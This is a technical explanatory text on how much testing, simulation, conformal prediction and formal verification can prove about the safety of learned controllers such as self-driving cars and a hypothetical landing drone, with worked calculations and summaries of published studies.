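Road traffic provides the largest body of test evidence for any learned control system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that they were 20% safer than that, allowing for some deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles. These distances seemed out of reach at the time. Even in 2020, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven only about 20 million miles autonomously.

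By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, approximate number | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
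| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These miles support a strong claim about injuries. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, 183 injury crashes give a 95% upper bound of 0.76 per million miles, 13% above the observed rate of 0.67. Three serious crashes give a bound of 0.029 per million miles, which is 2.6 times the observed rate but still far below the human rate of 0.21. Testing gives bounds close to the observed rate for common events and looser bounds for rarer ones.

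The comparison with human drivers has some weaknesses. Drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so the company has to estimate how many. Its figures for human drivers cover ordinary streets and exclude freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in injury crashes, but the results may not carry over to rural highways or snow.

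Waymo's driving results do not yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. The figure is also based on a national death rate, and Waymo advises against using national averages because risk varies so much from place to place. Waymo's other evidence on deaths comes from simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

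These miles are still far too few to show that a system meets aviation limits. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to show a rate of one failure per billion hours.

### When the software changes

All these formulas assume that the system stays the same during and after the test. Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company explains that dividing the miles between releases would leave too few for each, and that vehicle safety researchers commonly combine versions in this way. The combined figures fairly describe how safe the fleet has been, but they do not give a bound for a newly deployed release. For individual releases, Waymo relies on a separate assessment before deployment.

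Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad software fix can do, and that testing can build confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time. In some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a network is a more drastic change than most software fixes, which programmers can often confine to a few lines. Retraining to improve the drone's landings in gusts can also change the commands it gives in still air.

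Developers of self-driving cars have published data showing that human supervisors had to take over less often over the years. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend to decide whether a car is safe. The trend can continue even if some updates make the car worse, and a forecast based on it will miss a bad update until the next failure occurs.

Conservative Bayesian inference can count earlier tests as partial evidence for a new version if the assessor has good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had passed its 69 million miles of testing and then received an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million. That is far more than the original car needed because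 the original test began with 90% confidence in the design goal, while the assessor of the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

Old evidence also loses value when operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example in which 1,000 clean driving scenarios from winter replace only about 120 in summer, even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They kept the software fixed and left software updates for future work.

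For the drone, the time between updates limits what testing can prove. The hundred test drones make about 300,000 landings a month. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month and cannot justify using results from earlier versions as evidence, testing can at best bound each version's failure rate at one per 100,000 landings, ten times the target rate.

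## Can simulation measure failures too rare to test for?

A simulator can run thousands of landings at once, and the engineer chooses the wind, sensor errors and starting position for each. Running more landings has limited benefit, and most of the progress has come from choosing their conditions well. All the rates below are for the simulated drone, and the real drone's rates may differ.

### Plain random simulation

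In plain Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws the conditions of each landing from the operating profile, runs the landing and counts the failures. A landing scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent landings has variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation of that average as a fraction of p:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

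For rare failures, the precision of the estimate depends only on the expected number of failures, Np. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. At one failure per million landings, that means simulating 100 million landings, or 190 years of flight at one minute per landing. A thousand processors running at real-time speed would need 69 days, so a manufacturer that retrains the network every month would replace it before the simulation finished.

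Putting an upper bound on a failure rate takes fewer simulated runs than measuring it. In about two days, the same processors could simulate the 3 million failure-free landings needed for a 95% upper bound. Measuring a failure rate at the airliner's limit of one per billion hours to within 10% would take 100 billion simulated hours.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. It has four steps:

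1. Choose a new distribution q, the proposal, that produces dangerous conditions more often than the operating profile p does.
2. Draw N sets of conditions from q and simulate a landing under each.
3. Give each failed landing x the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is small if q made those conditions much more common than they really are. Safe landings score zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

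The result is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

In the earlier crude gust model, the strongest gust has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. The drone fails when that gust is more than 9.5 metres per second above average, which happens once per million landings. The engineer moves the centre of the bell curve up by 9.5 metres per second, so that half of the simulated landings fail. A gust exactly at the limit is now 79,000 times as common as in the original model, so a failure there has a weight of 1/79,000. A gust one metre per second stronger has a weight of about 1/850,000. In 540 landings, about 270 fail, with an average weight of about two in a million. The estimate is 270 × 0.000002 / 540, or one in a million, with a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation needs about 180,000 times as many landings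 for the same precision.

Producing more failures can make the estimate much less accurate. If the engineer moves the curve up by 19 instead of 9.5, almost every landing fails, but getting the error down to 10% now takes 34 million landings. Nearly all the failures come from gusts far above the limit, which have negligible weights, so the estimate depends on the few that come from gusts near the limit. The engineer therefore has to know roughly where the most likely failures are, which is easy when failure depends on one gust but hard when it depends on 600 control decisions.

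### Reaching the rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting needs less advance knowledge. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly likely ones, using a score for how close each landing came to an unsafe state. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe an adaptive version, which for the drone could go as follows:

1. Simulate 2,000 landings from the operating profile and rank them by how close they came to danger.
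2. Discard the safer half. The score at the cut becomes the new threshold, and a landing has a probability of about one half of passing it.
3. Replace the discarded landings with copies of the survivors. Change the wind and sensor errors of each copy at random, and accept only changes that keep it past the threshold and respect the operating profile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches the unsafe state, then multiply the probabilities of all the stages.

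Twenty successive halvings give a probability of about one in a million. If the copies were fully independent, each stage of 2,000 landings would add 1/2,000 to the squared relative error, so twenty stages, or about 40,000 landings in all, would give a relative error of 10%. For a failure rate of one in a billion, thirty stages of 3,000 landings, or 90,000 in all, would give the same error, while plain simulation would need a thousand times as many landings as it does for one in a million. Real copies resemble the landings they were copied from, so the method needs more landings than these figures to reach that error.

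Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually as danger approaches. If the drone's software failed without warning, no landing would count as close to failure, so splitting would have no intermediate stages to use. For traffic violations, *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time.

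### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing has the narrower aim of finding the most likely way for the system to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues use a reinforcement-learning program to pick a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, at each time step. The program receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. It also gets a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure if it doesn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

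Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system the FAA was developing. They searched for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters between two and three aircraft and gave the results to the development team. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods did.

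A search of this kind can find failures for developers to fix, but it does not measure the failure rate. The most likely failing sequence may account for a tiny part of the total probability of failure if the drone can fail in thousands of slightly less likely ways. Lee and colleagues also note that such methods generally cannot prove that failures are absent, so a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety.

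### How large the savings have been

Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic with five other vehicles. A run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision. This happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with plain simulation, but plain simulation was more efficient for failures more common than about one in a thousand. The team then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution and can calculate each sample's probability density, which importance sampling needs for its weights. Importance sampling with the flow reduced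 the variance about a hundredfold.

In one failure, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Neither part had failed badly on its own, so testing each separately would have missed the problem.

The largest reported reduction in testing comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car. The other vehicles mostly drove as people do in recorded data, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because almost every moment in traffic is harmless and gives no information about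 crashes. Feng and colleagues made the training data "dense" by removing the harmless moments and joining up the critical ones. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

The trained traffic raised the crash rate on that highway from 1.6 per ten million tests to 3.2 per thousand. Importance weights then converted the result back to a rate for normal traffic. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

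| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

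On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that a computer inserted into its view of the road.

The result for the two-lane highway is the most convincing, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of it and got matching crash rates. Nobody can check the track results in this way. The track tests also needed surprisingly few runs. The gust example would need about 160 landings for the same precision, even though the engineer there knows exactly what makes the drone fail. Either the trained traffic is very good at causing crashes, or it misses some of the ways the car can crash. The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so its crash rates would not include a failure caused by sunlight, like OpenPilot's.

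### Newer samplers

When a controller acts many times, a run's weight is the product of one factor for each step at which the proposal differs from the operating profile. If the proposal makes each of the drone's 600 disturbances just 5% likelier, the product differs from 1 by a factor of about five trillion. Feng and colleagues limited this growth by intervening only at critical moments. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, instead trained a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the system's current state. For a pendulum balanced upright, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning. This produced failures on both sides, while 200 plain simulations produced none. The method's estimates were more accurate than the baselines'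 on four test systems.

Other researchers generate failures with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) found a wider range of failures in robot tasks than earlier black-box methods did. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly refits a simple sampling distribution to the most dangerous samples so far. In one comparison, the diffusion model scored 0.90 for coverage of the true failures, and the cross-entropy method scored 0.48. However, the exact probability density of a diffusion model's samples is hard to calculate, so these models are better suited to finding failures than to measuring their rate.

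Recent work in general reliability engineering concentrates on systems that can fail in several separate ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of proposals and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in a hundred to one in 100,000, which is not as low as the drone's target. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals together and penalise overlap so that they cover different kinds of failure. They also draw some training samples from a broad distribution, in case there are failures where the proposals have not reached. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) instead reduces the computation per run by replacing the simulator with a faster approximation,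 which it improves where the proposal concentrates.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the drone has a second weakness. On 3.4 landings per million, in ordinary wind, the height sensor reads far too high and the drone hits the ground too fast. The true failure rate is then 4.4 per million. The engineer doesn't know about this weakness and runs the same 540 landings, with stronger gusts and unchanged sensor errors.

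The chance that any of the 540 landings has the sensor failure is about 1 in 500, so the engineer will almost always get the same estimate as before, one failure per million with an apparent error of 10%. The true rate is more than four times as high. The apparent error is small because it is calculated from the spread of the observed weights, and the gust failures have similar weights. Even if a sensor failure did occur, it would usually coincide with a strong simulated gust, so it would have a tiny weight and raise the estimate by only about 2%.

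The method is still unbiased, but that guarantees little about the single batch an engineer runs. In an extremely rare batch, a sensor failure would coincide with an average gust. That landing would have a weight of 79,000, and the estimated probability of failure would be about 147, which is impossible, since a probability can't exceed 1. Averaged over a vast number of batches, such overestimates make up for all the low estimates.

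*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its example, a bell-curve variable causes failure if it is either very high or very low, but the proposal covers only the high side. With any practical number of runs, the estimate settles at the probability of the high side alone, and the apparent error stays small. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave an estimate about 50% too low, often with an apparent relative error below 5%. Splitting gave an estimate 30–40% too low. Splitting can lose a kind of failure when few early samples lead towards it, because all the later copies descend from the early samples.

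Learned samplers can fail in the same way. When Feng and colleagues let their traffic network learn from situations it had generated, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls the problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even as the sampler produces more of the rare events.

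### Methods that give an upper bound

Most of these results are estimates with error bars and not certified bounds, because nothing in the sample limits the probability of the failures it missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a true bound by always drawing a fixed share of the runs from the operating profile. This is a defensive mixture. If half of the runs come from the operating profile, q is never less than half of p, so no weight can exceed 2. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

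m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where m is the average weighted score, V its sample variance, and W the largest possible weight. The method assumes independent runs and known formulas for both distributions.

Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a simulated quadrotor that used a conventional controller and had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. After a million runs, their bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, and the standard bound from plain simulation was 1.43%. The true failure rate was about 1.37%, so both bounds were tight.

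The formula works less well for rare failures. Its last term remains even if no run fails, and at 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, where N is the number of runs. To certify a rate of at most one failure per million landings, the engineer would need more than 8.6 million runs, nearly three times as many as plain simulation would need if no run failed. Runs aimed at gusts cannot rule out an unknown sensor failure, so any bound that allows for one has to rely on the ordinary runs in the mixture.

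To do better, an engineer must assume something about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues assume that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails, so every safe run proves that all milder conditions are safe. Their program treats everything outside this proven region as a failure, then trains a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that keeps all unproven conditions on the failure side. The enlarged failure set contains every real failure. Because the set's shape is known, the program can search it systematically for the likeliest point in each part and aim samples at all of these points. In the two-dimensional test, the resulting upper bounds held even for probabilities around 10⁻²⁴, with 30,000 runs in total. The theory describes how the number of runs needs to grow as failures become rarer, but it does not directly give a 95% bound for a particular number of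 runs.

The assumption is plausible for a bridge under load but harder to defend for the drone, because a drone whose network was trained mostly in calm air and severe gusts could land safely in both and still tip over in a moderate gust.

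## What do conformal prediction and the scenario approach guarantee?

The zero-failure bound only uses whether each landing failed, so a landing in which the drone nearly tipped over counts the same as one in which it stayed level. Conformal prediction and the scenario approach, two statistical methods that have become popular in research on learned controllers, can also use a measurement of how close each run came to danger. This measurement helps set safety margins, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to prove a very small failure probability.

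### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses measurements from past runs to set a limit that the next run will probably respect. The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets the limit with data that played no part in training. Suppose an engineer gives each landing a danger score, which rises as the drone gets closer to an unsafe state and reaches 100 when it enters one. The method then has four steps:

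1. Finish training the network, and choose δ, the acceptable probability that a landing exceeds the limit.
2. Fly K new landings from the operating profile, called the calibration runs. Score each by its most dangerous moment and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (K + 1)(1 − δ), round it up to a whole number p, and take the score in position p as the threshold C.
4. Conclude that the next landing will score at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

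With 999 calibration landings and δ = 1%, p is 990. If the 990th score is 71, the next landing will score at most 71 with probability at least 99%.

The proof is a counting argument. If the 999 landings and the next one are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all are ranked by score. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case its score is at most 71. Lindemann and colleagues add in their survey that, if scores vary continuously, the true probability exceeds 1 − δ by at most 1/(K + 1), so the stated coverage is very close to the true coverage.

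This argument holds regardless of how the network works, because the engineer only has to rank the scores. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats a whole simulator as a random number generator. Its bounds depend on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, and are the same for a simple robot as for a simulated hand with 20 degrees of freedom holding an egg.

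A poor model makes the threshold less useful, but the guarantee still holds. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained surrogate models, which take little compute to run, to predict how safely a simulated system would behave. If a surrogate predicts poorly because it had too little training data, the method gives a wider range of possible outcomes at the same stated probability.

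Conformal prediction starts from a chosen probability δ and computes the threshold C from data. A safety target instead fixes the threshold, which for the drone is a score of 100, and the engineer wants to know the probability of reaching it. One solution is to set δ to one in a million and check whether C is below 100.

This takes a lot of data, because position p exists among the K scores only if K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is 999,999 landings for the drone's target. With fewer landings, the threshold is infinite, which is valid but useless. With exactly 999,999, the threshold is the highest score, so all of those landings must be free of failure.

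Using scores does not reduce the number of test landings needed to certify a given failure rate. If the highest score in 999 landings is only 60, failures are probably much rarer than one in a thousand. But conformal prediction cannot certify a rate below one in a thousand, because that would require an assumption about how scores above 60 are distributed.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one data set

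The guarantee from a million landings is the weaker kind, which averages over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. The stronger kind, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls a calibration-conditional certificate, ensures that the chance of collecting a set that gives too low a threshold is at most β.

The difference is easy to calculate when the threshold is the highest calibration score. The threshold is then too low only if none of the K calibration landings is among the most dangerous one-millionth of all possible landings. This happens with probability (1 − δ)^K, where δ is one in a million. With 999,999 calibration landings, about 37% of drones calibrated this way would have a threshold that later landings exceed more than once in a million.

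To reduce this risk to 5%, the engineer must solve (1 − δ)^K = 0.05 for K. This is the formula for failure-free testing, and it again gives about 3 million landings.

Some convenient formulas ask for far more. One correction in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues replaces the level 1 − δ in step 3 with

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

For the drone's target at 95% confidence, this correction gives an infinite threshold with fewer than 1.5 trillion landings. A second correction, designed for small δ, needs fewer than 20 million. The exact calculation uses the beta distribution, which describes how coverage varies between calibration sets, and needs 3 million. All three provide the same guarantee, and the first two need more landings only because their formulas are looser.

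### The scenario approach

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for a controller that already exists. In the scenario approach, the engineer uses the same data to choose a design and to certify it. The engineer samples m random scenarios, such as wind patterns, and finds the best design that is safe in all of them. They can also discard r of the most restrictive scenarios to improve performance.

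O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, set out the resulting guarantee. Let d be the number of adjustable values in the design. The probability that the chosen design violates its safety constraint in a new scenario is greater than δ with probability at most

Σ (m choose i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to r + d − 1.

This binomial tail is the probability that an event occurs fewer than r + d times in m trials if it has probability δ in each trial. The probability of a violation, averaged over the possible samples, is at most (r + d)/(m + 1).

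The number of adjustable values matters because it limits how many scenarios determine the best design. The theory assumes a convex problem, in which if two designs are safe in a scenario, any blend of them is too. With d adjustable values, at most d scenarios then determine the best design, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A new scenario can make the design unsafe only if it would be one of the determining scenarios in the enlarged set of m + 1. If no scenarios are discarded, the chance of that is at most d/(m + 1). With discarding, the formula above applies only if the engineer removes the scenarios that determine the solution, d at a time.

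This proof does not depend on the controller's inner workings either, but it requires many more scenarios when the design has many adjustable values. Meeting the drone's target at 95% confidence takes 3 million scenarios for one adjustable value, 15.7 million for ten, and about 10 billion for 10,000, which is a small number of weights for a neural network. The original theory also requires a convex problem, which training a network is not, although researchers have recently extended it to some nonconvex ones. An engineer can avoid both difficulties by training the network first and then using the scenario approach to set a single value, such as a safety threshold.

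With one adjustable value and no discarded scenarios, the binomial tail is (1 − δ)^m, the zero-failure formula. O'Sullivan and colleagues proved that the connection between the scenario approach and conformal prediction is general. Ranking the danger scores and ignoring the r highest is a scenario problem with one adjustable value, and solving it gives the conformal guarantees.

Choosing between finished networks by their test results also lowers confidence in the guarantee. If an engineer tests 20 networks and keeps the one with the best result, that result may be due to chance. Vincent and colleagues show that the bounds must be corrected for this, which some earlier work did not do. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the 20 candidates, so each needs about 6 million clean landings instead of 3 million.

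### Combining guarantees over 600 decisions

Some methods predict the system's state at every time step and need all the predictions to hold at once. They can combine the steps with a union bound, since the chance that at least one prediction fails is no more than the sum of the chances of failure at each step. To keep the total risk at or below δ over H steps, the engineer allows each step a risk of δ/H.

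Dividing the one-in-a-million target across the drone's 600 control decisions leaves each decision an allowed risk of one in 600 million. Conformal prediction would then need at least 600 million calibration landings to give finite thresholds, even for the average guarantee. The number is this large mostly because the union bound counts overlapping risks repeatedly. A gust that spoils the prediction at decision 40 will usually spoil it at decision 41 too, but the bound adds the two risks as if they never occurred together.

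The alternative is to score each landing once, as a whole, as in the four steps above. There is then nothing to add up, so the minimum returns to about a million landings. The decisions within a landing can depend on each other in any way, as long as the landings are independent.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, compared the two approaches for monitors that predict failures while a system is running. They found that the union bound made predictions more cautious but let an engineer see which part of the safety requirement was at risk, and when.

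### What researchers have certified

In the first of their two tests, Lindemann and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter avoiding the ground. A neural network predicted the aircraft's altitude over the next two seconds, in 200 steps. The monitor gave an all-clear if the predicted altitude stayed above 750 metres by more than the conformal threshold. The team trained the network on 1,520 flights, calibrated the monitor on 5,680 others, and set δ to 5%.

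The prediction was too optimistic by more than the threshold in four of 100 test flights, close to the expected five, and every all-clear was correct. The union-bound version allowed each step a risk of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. With 5,680 calibration flights, the threshold at every step was the largest error in the calibration data.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with two neural networks that steered a car around a long bend. CARLA runs in real time, so the team had only 200 calibration drives for each network and used only whole-drive scores. For the requirement to stay near the centre of the lane, the predictions stayed within the threshold in 95 of 100 test drives with each network. The method gave one wrong all-clear for the first network and none for the second.

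In both tests, the guarantee is that at most 5% of runs receive an all-clear and then break the requirement. It does not limit how often the aircraft or car fails, or ensure that 95% of all-clears are correct. If the monitor gave an all-clear on only half of the runs, up to 10% of those all-clears could be wrong. The team also points out that the guarantee holds only on average.

The team chose the 5% in advance. With a more cautious threshold, the same data could have supported a lower figure, down to a δ of one in 5,681 for the aircraft and one in 201 for the car.

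Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, certified a much lower rate with far more simulation. They started with a neural network that estimates how close a system will come to danger from each starting state under the best possible control. The network marks states with good enough estimates as safe. Traditional methods calculate the set of safe states on a grid and become impractical beyond about five state variables. One of Lin and Bansal's examples, three vehicles avoiding each other, has nine.

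A set was checked by drawing random states from it, simulating the system from each one and counting the failures. In the three-vehicle example, 731 of 3,684,118 states led to a collision, or 0.0198%. At 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of the set was unsafe. This bound is tight, at 6% above the observed rate.

They then required a bound of 0.01%, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of error, for the vehicles and for a simulated rocket landing. Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes enlarged the rocket's certified set by 9.6%. When they added no-go zones near the landing area, only the retrained network gave a certifiable set.

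The rocket task resembles the drone's, but the 0.01% is the share of starting states in the certified set from which the rocket fails. It equals the failure rate of real landings only if their starting states follow the same distribution as the samples. The simulation also had no wind, and Lin and Bansal left disturbances for future work.

In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of simulations. They simulated a racing drone trying to overtake another on the way to a gate. A neural network first guessed the states from which the drone could overtake safely. The method then simulated mostly states near the edge of the safe set, where the guess was most likely to be wrong, and updated the guess after each result.

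Choosing samples this way breaks the usual assumption that they are independent, so the team adapted Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm whose bound depends on how many samples are needed to determine the final model, much as a few scenarios determine the best design in the scenario approach. They used conformal prediction to check that the method was choosing samples where the model's errors were large.

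The resulting bounds on the probability of misjudging a state ranged from 1.2% to 2.2%. Lin and Bansal's method, with its most favourable settings, gave bounds of 0.3% to 1.5% but needed more samples. The race has 12 state variables, but the experiments varied only two to four at a time. The lowest bound came from the four-variable case, where the team accepted a 15% risk that the calibration was misleading, compared with 5% in the two-variable cases. The comparisons left out attempts that had not finished after 70 rounds of sampling.

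| Study | What the bound limits | Bound | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues, aircraft and car | Runs with an all-clear that then break the requirement | 5% | 50,000 |
| Deglurkar and colleagues, drone race | States wrongly judged safe or unsafe | 1.2–2.2% | 12,000–22,000 |
| Lin and Bansal, vehicles and rocket | Unsafe states in the certified set | 0.01% | 100 |

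None of these is a failure rate per task under an operating profile, so the last column shows only roughly how far each is from the drone's target.

### The Delft objection

Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that some of this work misuses conformal prediction. They call three papers incorrect, including those by Lin and Bansal and by Vincent and colleagues. Their term "training-conditional" refers to the stronger guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the data actually collected.

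Coppola and Mazo's main argument concerns scores that record only whether a run was safe. With such scores, conformal prediction may predict "safe" or "safe or unsafe" for the next run. The second prediction is always correct but gives no information. Coppola and Mazo point out that the method can reach its promised confidence by making this prediction often enough.

Their example has only two calibration runs. With suitable settings, the method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs fail and "safe" otherwise. One version of the theorem then guarantees, with at least 25% confidence, a prediction that is correct at least half the time. If the system fails 60% of the time, a prediction of "safe" is correct only 40% of the time, so the method reaches the guaranteed accuracy only when both runs fail, which has a probability of 36%. The theorem holds in this case only because "safe or unsafe"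 is always correct, even though it is uninformative.

Suppose that one of the two runs fails. The method predicts "safe", and an engineer might conclude with 25% confidence that the failure probability is at most 50%. Coppola and Mazo object that this bound is false, since the true probability is 60%, and that the theorem gives no confidence interval for the failure probability.

The example shows why the theorem should not be read as a statement about one result, but it does not rule out a valid bound. For instance, a rule could report a limit of 100% if both runs fail and 50% otherwise. When the true failure probability is at most 50%, this rule is always correct. When it is higher, the rule is correct if both runs fail, which has a probability above 25%. The rule is therefore a 25% confidence bound. The zero-failure bound works in the same way, since a drone that does not meet its safety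 target gets a correct result only if a failure occurs during the test.

Coppola and Mazo's other objection is more serious. The conformal theorem requires the engineer to fix the error rate before seeing the calibration data, but Lin and Bansal based it on the number of failures they observed. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, agree that this is a mistake and correct it with a union bound, which makes the guarantee hold for every possible failure count at once. With K runs, there are K + 1 possible counts, from none to all, so the correction divides the permitted risk of error by K + 1.

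In their test on a simulated oscillator, the repair raised the average bound from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 runs, and from 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000. The repair has a much larger effect for rare failures. To certify the drone's target at 95% confidence, the repaired method would need nearly 20 million landings without a failure, instead of 3 million.

Both drawbacks are avoidable, because the standard calculation for a test on fresh runs already allows for a failure count that is unknown in advance. Coppola and Mazo recommend such calculations, including the Clopper–Pearson method from 1934. That method gives the formula Lin and Bansal used, so their numerical bounds remain valid for any set chosen before sampling, even though their conformal proof does not. Dietrich and colleagues also recommend testing on fresh runs when the aim is a tight bound, and see conformal prediction as more useful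 for correcting a poor estimate of the reachable set.

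## How large a neural network controller can be proved safe?

A deterministic proof covers every case within its stated limits, including dangerous ones that sampling would miss. Verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, can now settle some questions about networks with over a hundred million weights, but only questions about the network alone. When the proof must also cover the machine that the network controls, the networks have to be far smaller. In the main 2026 comparison of tools for these closed-loop proofs, no network had more than a thousand neurons, and no successful proof covered more than 40 seconds of motion.

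### Enclosing a network's outputs

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its output for a sum z is max(0, z). An engineer who wants a proof first chooses a range for each of the network's inputs, such as 20 to 22 metres for height. Together, the ranges form a box that contains infinitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can't run the network on each of them. Instead, it calculates limits that the outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the box.

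A toy network shows how this works. It has one input, x, which lies between −2 and 2, and two neurons:

A = max(0, x + 1)

B = max(0, x)

The output, A − B, is zero when x is below −1, rises to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, and then stays at 1. Suppose the output is an adjustment to rotor power that must never exceed 1.2. The network meets this requirement, and the verifier has to prove it.

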